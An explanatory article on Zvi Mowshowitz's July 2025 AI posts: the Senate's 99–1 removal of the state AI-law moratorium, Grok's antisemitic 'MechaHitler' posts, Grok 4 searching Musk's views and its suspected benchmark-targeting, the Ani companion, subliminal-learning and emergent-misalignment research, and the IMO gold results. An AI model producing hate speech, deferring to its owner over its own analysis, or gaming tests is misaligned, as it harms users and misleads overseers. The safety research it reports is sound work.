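# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI posts of July 2025: the state-law moratorium, Grok, the Math Olympiad and the AI Action Plan

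## What are these posts, and why did Mowshowitz think the state-law moratorium lost 99–1?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter mostly about artificial intelligence. Every week he publishes a long numbered post in which he sorts the AI news under recurring headings, quotes other people at length and gives his own verdict. He covers events that need more space in separate posts. He uses the leading models daily and likes much of what they do. He worries most that companies will build AI far more capable than people, and that humans will then lose control of the future and possibly die out.

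A few terms recur below. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests and risks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user's message. Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same subject.

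On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Mowshowitz thought the moratorium lost because a few Republicans turned against it, out of concern for children and musicians and distrust of big technology companies. He concluded that the margin was so wide because party leaders knew they had lost and arranged a show of unity, though he reached this explanation only after someone corrected him.

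### The ten-year text and the Byrd rule

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he had suggested the moratorium in a 2024 paper, modelling it on a 1998 law against state taxes on internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The proposal reached Congress in May 2025 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), alongside $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision, which would cover a tool that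 ranks job applicants.

The moratorium exempted laws that remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it, and general laws that treat AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job. It would have blocked state laws written specifically to put duties on AI developers.

In the Senate this ran into a procedural problem. The budget bill was a reconciliation bill, which can pass by simple majority because debate time is limited and supporters don't need 60 votes to end it. The Senate adopted the Byrd rule in the 1980s to stop senators from loading such bills with unrelated policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists the rule's six tests, and a provision that fails any one of them is "extraneous". Two of the tests mattered here. A provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, unless it is a term or condition of some spending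 that does. It also fails if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its real purpose. Any senator can object to a passage, and if the presiding officer upholds the objection on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the passage is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Overriding the rule takes 60 votes.

A ban on enforcing state laws moves no federal money by itself, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, made it a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for extra money under the federal broadband programme. A critical analysis on the committee's website argued that the wording froze the programme's entire $42.45 billion until states certified compliance, even for states that wanted none of the new funds. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian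 cleared the text, reopened her review and cleared it again in late June, on the understanding that the condition applied only to $500 million in new funding.

Mowshowitz had thought the moratorium was a test ahead of a later, more serious attempt, and that most observers expected the Byrd rule to block it, but it survived the rule.

### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

By then the provision had opponents in both state government and Congress. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, counted legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them. Republican critics in the Senate included Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act to stop AI tools from copying a singer's voice without consent.

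On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause that would spare state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's rights in their own name, voice and likeness. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that the exemptions would probably fail because the new text spared the listed laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden is disproportionate nearly by definition. Arnold and Bullock also expected companies to be able to sue over the point themselves, which would have left the courts to decide whether the listed laws were exempt.

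On Monday, advocacy groups pushed the analysis to Senate leaders, and the Trump allies Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer. Late that night, Blackburn dropped the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, on an amendment to strike the whole section. Cruz withdrew the compromise. The Senate voted after four in the morning, during an all-night session, and Cruz himself voted to strike the section. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) notes that Tillis opposed the wider budget bill, while Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. Neither account treats his vote as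 support for the moratorium. The rest of the bill passed the Senate 51–50, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

### What Mowshowitz argued

Mowshowitz published his account, *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* ("Big Beautiful Bill"), within days. He began with Blackburn's reason for backing out, which was that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. Mowshowitz thought she was worried about the wrong dangers but was right that Congress shouldn't stop others from acting if it won't act itself.

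He then disputes the fear that a rash state law would be permanent. The moratorium itself was a counterexample, since it would have suspended laws already on the books. The National Retail Federation, which backed it, praised it for covering both existing and future laws. If Congress can suspend a state law after it passes, it can wait to see which laws do harm and preempt those, or it can preempt one subject at a time, whenever it has a federal rule ready.

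These two arguments are in tension. A Congress too gridlocked to regulate AI may also be too gridlocked to override a bad state law, which outside a budget bill would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. One reader of the post argued that a significant rule in one state is in practice a national rule, because the internet crosses state lines. Another replied that Congress can legislate whenever it wants. That is true, but it doesn't help a company that has to comply this year. Still, the moratorium came close to passing, which suggests that it is easier to find votes in Congress for blocking state AI laws than for passing federal ones. If so, waiting would do less harm than the moratorium's supporters feared.

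According to Mowshowitz, all the opposition that mattered was Republican, much of it from the most pro-Trump part of the party. These opponents talked about privacy, children, copyright, bias against conservatives and the power of big technology firms. Almost nobody mentioned catastrophe, though he presumed that concern about it had some influence. His account is fair only as a description of the swing votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, four Republicans were enough, but Blackburn's reversal would not have mattered without those Democratic votes.

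Transformer reached much the same view, more bluntly. It credited AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation with building the coalition, but said Blackburn had been content to sign on while she believed children and musicians were protected. Transformer bet that the moratorium would have passed if it had blocked only state laws aimed at extreme risks. I find no evidence against that in the episode, which is uncomfortable for people who share Mowshowitz's priorities.

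He concluded from this that opponents of a terrible bill can point to everything wrong with it, including flaws they don't much care about, and need to win over only a few members of the other side. Supporters of a good bill, he thought, have to say what it is really for, because that purpose has to survive the drafting. One reader asked whether the opposite lesson followed. The winning side had combined grievances from people who agreed on little else, so why not pass a good bill the same way, by adding things other factions want or making expedient, insincere arguments?

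The objection is partly right. A fight to block a measure can't confirm Mowshowitz's advice about good bills, which he took from an essay by Nate Soares urging people to say openly what they believe about AI's dangers. But Blackburn's actions that weekend give his advice some support. She joined the coalition to get particular protections, and she left it for a day once she thought she had them. Allies recruited that way might help pass a bill and then give up its central provisions in the final negotiation.

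### Reading the 99

Mowshowitz first described the vote as a preference cascade, in which people drop a position once they see others dropping it. In his account, senators had known the moratorium looked bad and abandoned it as soon as they had political cover.

Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, told him this was wrong. Chilson said Blackburn's reversal had thrown the Republican conference into chaos just before the final vote on the whole budget bill. He said leaders wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite the party and to signal that the tally didn't reflect senators' actual positions, but Tillis, who had played little part in the fight, cast the one dissenting vote. Chilson called the real contest "a really close win" for the opponents.

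Mowshowitz rewrote his ending, said he saw no reason to disbelieve Chilson, and kept a smaller cascade in his account. In his next weekly post, *AI #123*, he settled on an explanation he credited to the commentator Daniel Eth, that support fell quickly once the opposition passed 50 votes, and leaders then sought 100 to hide how far it had fallen.

Chilson and Cruz both had an interest in making the loss look narrow, and Cruz told reporters that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stuck with it. But their opponents also remembered the fight as close. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media said that only hours before the vote, the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. On Monday evening a reporter had counted three likely Republican defectors, one short of the number needed, while Davis insisted there were more. So there is good evidence that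 the fight was close. The cascade is less certain, because a staged vote doesn't show the numbers needed to detect one, or how many of the 99 senators opposed preemption.

### The patchwork and the thousand bills

Supporters of the moratorium had serious arguments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected similar statements from manufacturers, retailers, chambers of commerce and start-ups. The start-ups made the strongest argument, that large companies can pay lawyers to track every state's laws but small ones may give up. Others said that the United States could not risk being slowed down while competing with China, or that a pause would give Congress time to write a consistent national standard.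 Mowshowitz answered that Congress showed no sign of writing one.

Much of the case for the moratorium rested on the number of AI bills pending. An article in Lawfare, for instance, warned of a thousand, most of them in the states. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He found that roughly 40 per cent were not really about AI, which leaves 600. About 90 per cent of those put no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves 60. Adler said he would be surprised to see more than 40 or so proposals in a year that were relevant to developers of the most advanced models. About 80 per cent of state bills never become law, so Mowshowitz calculated that about eight of those 40 would pass.

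The figure of eight is rough, because it applies the passage rate of state bills in general to an unusual and heavily lobbied group. Adler expected the "vast majority" of the 40 to fail. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) later counted 219 AI bills signed into law, 62 per cent of them in states that Trump had won. It also cited Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, for the view that only a few dozen of the thousand bills were substantive regulation, which is the same order of magnitude as Adler's 40.

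Mowshowitz wrote that even one law can be "a big something", so he wasn't claiming that eight were harmless. Eight laws are far from a thousand rulebooks, but two or three important ones could still conflict. Adler asked critics to point to such contradictions directly, which would be a better argument for preemption than any total.

### The attempts that followed

Mowshowitz warned at the outset that the moratorium's supporters would try again, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee where the text began, promised that same week to do so. The White House's AI Action Plan later in July included a passage on states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025, according to FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal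 any of those laws, and by March 2026 legislators in 44 states and Washington, DC had introduced more than 800 AI bills in that year's sessions, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

Later proposals in Congress paired preemption of state laws with federal rules for AI. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which opens with a title on governing frontier AI and would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft, which would override state AI laws but also place a duty of care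 on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Both drafts come closer to what Mowshowitz had asked for, because each pairs preemption with federal rules. They also bear out his warning in *AI #123* that if the industry passed up the debate available in 2025, it would like the one in 2026 less. In July 2025 the companies were asking for ten years without state rules, and fourteen months later senators were discussing a power to stop a release.

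The states' laws remain in force for now. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue after the election, though they think the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

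## What went wrong with Grok, and how do models pick up traits nobody intended?

Over the holiday weekend of 4 July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, updated its chatbot, Grok, and Musk announced that it had improved significantly. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it replies publicly to anyone who tags it, and by Tuesday the account was praising Hitler.

Mowshowitz suspected that xAI had rushed to make Grok less "woke", through training as well as new instructions. xAI blamed the instructions. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but research from before and after the episode shows that training can give a model traits its developers never chose.

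### From partisan replies to "MechaHitler"

Grok's first odd replies were partisan. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be bad, Grok said yes and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It said no to the same question about Republicans. In *No, Grok, No*, his post on the episode, Mowshowitz wrote that Musk might well have wanted answers like these. Grok then posted replies about Jewish executives and subversive themes in Hollywood films, which a very charitable reader could still take as a report of what "critics" believed.

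That reading stopped being possible on 8 July, when the account named Hitler as the man to deal with hatred that it linked to Jewish surnames, called itself "MechaHitler", and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real user. Some of the provocation came from a troll account posing as a Jewish woman. According to PolitiFact, the account disowned its posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern time as an error by an earlier version of the model, and about an hour later it said that it was removing them and that xAI had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. For a while xAI let the account reply only with images. The next day Musk blamed the posts on Grok having been "too compliant to user prompts".

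Mowshowitz attached several caveats to the screenshots. People had obviously picked out the worst replies and worked to provoke them, which he considered a fair way to test a public system. Messages to Grok could also contain invisible instructions, which might have prompted replies that looked spontaneous. Grok had not become a propaganda machine on every subject, since it still criticised Trump over cuts to the National Weather Service. He thought "proclaimed itself MechaHitler" slightly exaggerated what had happened.

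### Instructions or training?

Grok seemed to answer political questions by finding a few sources and confidently repeating one of them. Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether xAI had steered the choice of sources or Grok had just used whatever it found. One observer noticed that xAI had recently deleted instructions to be cautious about X posts and web results. If Grok then treated individual posts as fact, and was instructed to spell out every implication however offensive, it would produce a lot of bigotry. A few antisemitic replies could also make further ones more likely, because a language model continues a text by predicting what its author would write next.

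Other people blamed a single new line in the system prompt. Mowshowitz found the line fairly innocuous and was very confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had the same effect. He assumed by default that xAI had fine-tuned Grok toward a political outlook and that the other changes had contributed. He quoted a commentator known as Roon, who argued that prompting a model into right-wing views makes it contradict itself, because its habits and outlook come from training. Changing those properly takes thousands of carefully chosen example answers, and Mowshowitz suspected that xAI had looked for a shortcut.

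Fine-tuning could also have had broader effects than xAI intended, through what researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned a language model on examples of insecure code, then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming. Some of its answers were malicious, as if it had learned to be bad in general and not only to write bad code. Mowshowitz guessed that something like this played some part in Grok's behaviour and said it wouldn't surprise him if the part was large. He also wondered whether the link ran the other way, in which case nobody should trust Grok to write secure code.

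His own post contains evidence against this, because by all the reports he had seen, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account went wrong. If both ran on the same trained model, the difference must have come from the instructions and surrounding posts that the public account received. Fine-tuning could explain the difference only if the public account had its own model, or if the new instructions brought out something the model had already learned in training.

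xAI published a fuller explanation on 12 July, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the central passage. The company said it had run ablations, experiments that remove one element at a time to see what changes, and had traced the behaviour to three instructions. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values for the sake of an engaging answer and to reinforce whatever views a user had already brought to the thread.

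This is more plausible than the theory Mowshowitz rejected, because telling Grok to match the tone of a conversation lets other users set its tone, and on 8 July trolls were doing so. But Willison first suspected different lines of the prompt, including one that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. He then added a remark by the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt update at all. Ablations can show that the behaviour stops when the lines are removed, but not that the same lines would have had this effect on a model trained differently, and xAI's explanation did not describe how it had trained Grok.

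Mowshowitz disagreed with the popular joke that Grok had simply learned its owner's views. He expected he would have found Musk's real aim "rather vile", but he thought Musk would have stopped this result if he had foreseen it, because it embarrassed Musk and alienated powerful people.

### Grok 4 and its missing safety report

xAI launched Grok 4, a new model with very high benchmark scores, the day after the MechaHitler posts. Users soon found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Willison told the Associated Press that you could "watch it literally do a search on X" for what Musk had written. The model also searched the web when someone asked for its surname, and since it has none, it found the jokes about MechaHitler. The most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, concluded that its surname was Hitler.

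xAI explained the first habit as a chain of reasoning. Grok 4 worked out that an AI has no opinions, but that it was a product of xAI, and so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to agree with them. The company changed the system prompt, and Willison picked out a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". In *Grok 4 Various Things*, Mowshowitz compared the fix to whacking a mole. He accepted that a patch for one embarrassing case is sometimes the best option and always the fastest, but this one left the underlying problem alone. He was glad xAI hadn't applied it before release, because then nobody outside would have seen the warning signs.

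Grok 4 also arrived without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said MechaHitler was the smallest of the problems. He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish at least some test results with their models, and that nobody outside xAI could tell whether Grok 4 had received any safety training. Outside testers reported that it would help with dangerous requests, including ones about weapons and suicide, that other leading models usually refuse. Barak argued more broadly that handling everyday safety and catastrophic risk uses "the same muscles", so a company that doesn't test for small harms won't be ready for big ones. Mowshowitz relayed all this in *AI #125* but thought Barak was too generous, because he considered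 OpenAI's precautions inadequate as well.

Barak criticised xAI's conduct, which leaves open how much the episode shows about AI in general. The writer Sarah Constantin separated two claims that people were confusing. One was that xAI had been too careless to prevent behaviour that a competent company could prevent. The other was that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never behave that way. Boycotts and bad publicity can deal with carelessness, but an unsolved problem requires research and caution about relying on AI where mistakes matter. Constantin added that if xAI had merely been careless, the episode was no evidence about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

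Mowshowitz thought both claims were true. He expected commercial pressure to be enough if hateful speech were the only worry. He thought the general problem was unsolved, might have no solution, and would matter more as models became more capable. But keeping a chatbot from praising Hitler "is not this hard or this unsolved", he wrote, and other companies were managing it. This makes the MechaHitler incident weaker evidence for his deeper fears. It shows how a company behaves under pressure and that its staff couldn't predict the effects of their changes, but not that a careful company would have failed.

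Within days of Mowshowitz's verdict on xAI, the company announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Its three main American rivals got similar deals. Mowshowitz objected that Grok should not be allowed anywhere near classified material. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that a planned partnership between xAI and the government had collapsed over the MechaHitler posts.

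xAI did publish more about safety later that summer. It had issued a draft risk policy in February and promised an update within three months. The final framework came out well after that deadline, together with the company's first model card. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on safety, gave its review the title *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and Mowshowitz agreed with it. For the danger of a model working against its makers, xAI's main test was that Grok should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The reviewer objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. So xAI now had documents of the kind Barak had asked for, but they committed the company to very little.

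### Did the critics cause it?

Some people instead blamed the critics. They argued that because models learn from the internet, every article about Grok and Hitler would make the next version worse, and every warning about murderous AI would teach future systems to be murderous. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should therefore stop talking about Grok's identification with MechaHitler, and about AI doom more widely.

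Grok 4's surname search shows that talk about one model did change how its successor behaved. Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen that the problem was real but rejected the remedy. He estimated that ordinary people reacting to the news had written more than 90 per cent of the relevant text, and that at least 98 per cent of what caused Grok's troubles had nothing to do with people worried about extinction. These figures are guesses, but the order of events supports him, because trolls and xAI's own decisions produced the first MechaHitler posts before there was an incident to discuss. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI extinction, who compared people who blame the critics to engineers who build an aeroplane that explodes whenever someone online calls it unsafe, and then blame whoever said so. People will always write foolish and alarming things online,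 and a usable model has to work despite that.

### Ani and the case for better companions

In the same week, xAI gave paying subscribers "companions", which are talking animated characters. The best known was Ani, an anime-style young woman. Her system prompt described a girlfriend in a codependent relationship who expects the user's "undivided adoration", flies into jealous rages and usually takes the lead in explicit talk. Barak complained that the feature tried to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependence.

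Mowshowitz told readers not to use Ani because its instructions were written to make the user dependent. He had no objection to pornography, and he thought companies could build romantic companions that are fun and make people more confident. One tester reported that the sexual content continued after he set his age to 12, and Apple's store rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and up.

He returned to the subject on 28 July in *AI Companion Piece*, which is calmer than the reaction to Ani. He cited a Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, which found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that ranged from conversation practice to romance, but only 8 per cent reported romantic or flirtatious use. Mowshowitz also corrected Common Sense Media's claim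 that a third of teenage users preferred companions to people for serious conversations. The teenagers had been asked only whether they had ever chosen a companion over a person for such a conversation. He concluded that mass addiction to erotic chatbots was not happening, and said he worried more about the rest of the companion experience.

That worry was about whose interests a companion serves. An assistant that remembers a lot about its user can give better advice, and he had little sympathy for critics who treated personalisation as harmful in itself. The danger came when a company used the same knowledge to increase engagement and revenue at the user's expense. He expected competition to help, because leaving a chatbot, unlike leaving a social network, doesn't mean leaving friends behind. Personalisation would also make safety testing harder, since almost all tests use a model with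 no memory of the user.

Mowshowitz hoped that a company with a good reputation could sell an AI companion that encourages people to go out and make friends. The investor Byrne Hobart replied that customers would drop it for one that loves them as they are. A reader objected, more strongly, that social media had offered the same choice and the addictive version had won. Mowshowitz admitted that some users would choose the worse product. His argument depends on people recognising the difference, and he gave no example of a companion that had succeeded this way.

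404 Media's later discovery suggests that Ani's design was deliberate. Grok's website was exposing the prompts behind its characters, including Ani's and those for a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist" with wild theories.

### Traits that pass through numbers

xAI wrote Ani's personality into a prompt that anyone could read once it leaked. In the same month Alex Cloud and colleagues described a way for a model to acquire a trait that no reader could find in its training data. They called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

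Subliminal learning happens during distillation, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue short lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal. When Feng and colleagues did this with a teacher that loved cats, the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time under one method of fine-tuning and 3 per cent under another.

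The original paper found that teacher and student generally had to start from the same base model, and it gave a proof of why that should matter. In a simple version, both models start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training the teacher to love owls changes its weights by a small step d. On any input, that step shifts the teacher's outputs by roughly Jd, where J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The inner product of this movement with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher and will usually move some way toward it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts with different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only one very small step of training, so it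 explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

In *AI #127*, his weekly post of 31 July, Mowshowitz wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the result but had guessed the explanation at once. Every weight in a model affects many outputs, so a change that creates a preference for owls also alters thousands of unrelated outputs. A matching model that learns to copy those alterations will recreate the original change. The effect appeared in only one pair of different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which shared the same starting weights. He called the finding "important but narrow" and thought the key question was whether it extended further.

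Mowshowitz took his example of the practical danger from Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the paper. Suppose a developer notices that a model has learned to cheat during training, deletes every transcript in which it cheats, and trains an earlier, honest copy on the rest. The cheating could still return through transcripts that look clean, because the two copies share their starting weights. Mowshowitz concluded that a developer who dislikes a change has to go back fully and "leave no trace". The pseudonymous researcher Janus suggested using the effect to pass good values from a weaker model to a stronger one. Mowshowitz doubted this would help much, because the two models would need the same base and the stronger one might lose ability.

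Later experiments have largely confirmed the effect, though its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for Trump, one student named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for a control. Another company's model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reported that preferences passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences as well as numbers, even when the sentences contradicted the preference.

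Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a more detailed mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and adding a fixed pattern called a steering vector to it can push the model toward a trait. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Undoing the student's change along that pattern removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent the same idea with different patterns, which would explain why the trait transfers poorly between them.

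Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced it to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. In their tests the effect vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues replied that full training does transmit traits but needs far more data, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect with full training in a small model, so "artifact" seems too strong. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often shows only when the system prompt matches the one used in training, which is harder to dismiss. In one test, a student model named its teacher's favourite, the wolf, 98 per cent of the time under the matching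 prompt and 1 per cent under a different one.

Tang and colleagues also tested the question Mowshowitz had singled out. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent of students did, and their typical gain was less than one percentage point. A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but transfer is usually very weak without it. Other researchers have transferred preferences between unrelated models more easily with ordinary prose, although Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often find traces of the preference in that text.

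The description "important but narrow" has held up well so far. But the narrow case is common inside AI companies, where a new model often learns from the outputs of a closely related one. A developer who follows the repair that Marks described is also working with two closely related models.

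## What did the month's results show about how capable AI was?

In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. In the same month a randomised trial found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower. Mowshowitz accepted both results. He thought the Olympiad result suggested that large gains would follow in other kinds of reasoning. He thought the trial was sound, but that it had tested older tools on work that suited them badly. He put less trust in benchmark scores, especially Grok 4's.

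### Grok 4's scores

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and called it the most intelligent model in the world in its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025). Its best-known figure was 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists in subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. Grok 4 also scored 15.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples and then apply it. The previous best commercial model had managed about half that.

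Mowshowitz also reported less flattering results. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had measured Grok 4 at only 24 per cent on the same exam. On FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, the research group Epoch AI found that Grok 4 scored between 12 and 14 per cent, behind OpenAI's o4-mini at 19 per cent. It ranked 66th, below the previous Grok, on the comparison site Yupp, where people had tried it on some 6,000 requests of their own.

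The two exam figures are for different products. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives three results from xAI: 25.4 per cent for Grok 4 on its own, 38.6 per cent when it could run code and search the web, and 44.4 per cent for Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version that ran several copies of the model on a question and compared their answers. Artificial Analysis gives each model a single attempt at the exam's text-only questions, so its 24 per cent should be compared with xAI's 25.4. Mowshowitz compared it with the 44.4, which made xAI's claim look more inflated than it was.

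The foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-2 test also confirmed Grok 4's score, using puzzles xAI had never seen. Mowshowitz accepted that the result was real but suspected that xAI had trained Grok 4 with the test in mind, because the score was too good for a model that was otherwise merely decent.

The FrontierMath and Yupp results give Mowshowitz's doubts better support, though the Yupp ranking is hard to interpret. Yupp blamed Grok 4's low ranking on slow responses, but Mowshowitz pointed out that Yupp's top-rated model was extremely slow, and in the same post he praised Grok 4 for being fast.

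He didn't accuse xAI of cheating, but he thought its staff had been under great pressure to produce high scores and had used a lot of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers, on questions shaped like exam questions. This fits xAI's own account, which describes using more than ten times as much computing power for the training run as before, on a much larger stock of problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* found that Grok 4 had improved by working through longer calculations more reliably, not by finding the clever shortcuts that the best human competitors use.

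Cases like this had led Mowshowitz to a general rule, which was to expect a new model from any company except OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to do better on benchmarks than in use. In his view, those three do a lot of work on their models that no benchmark measures and mostly don't target scores, while other companies neglect the unmeasured work and often target the tests. He made a partial exception for the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he trusted not to target benchmarks. The rule also covered Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model released that month.

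It is a rule of thumb, and he gave no count of the models that had followed or broken it. He judged performance "in use" mostly from what users said, and they disagreed about Grok 4. Some mathematicians put it level with the best available models, while others found its writing poor and its coding unimpressive. He thought it was okay, which was slightly better than he had expected. He also thought people should not ignore benchmarks. He compared them to a school-leaver's SAT score, which is informative when it is high and tells you something different when it is much higher than everything else about the person would suggest.

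AI models have since scored higher on the exam, but in 2026 they were still far from solving it. Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the leader that year with 55.5 per cent, more than twice the score it gave Grok 4.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days. Contestants have four and a half hours for each day's three problems and may use only pen and paper. Graders award up to seven points for each written solution, so a perfect score is 42. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* reports that 72 of the 630 contestants won gold.

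Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored exactly 35, solving the first five problems and failing on the sixth. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the contest's coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems by itself. According to its announcement, which Willison reproduced, three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

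A year earlier, DeepMind had reached silver by solving four problems with two specialised systems. According to DeepMind's description, which Willison quotes, people first translated the problems by hand into a formal mathematical language in which software can check every step, and the systems then took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 both companies used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access.

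The change matters for training because software that can check an answer can also be used to reward the model automatically over millions of attempts. This is harder to do with several pages of argument in English, which take an expert hours to mark. OpenAI said it had found general methods for such hard-to-check work and had done very little specific to the contest. Google had specialised somewhat more, giving its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on approaching IMO problems.

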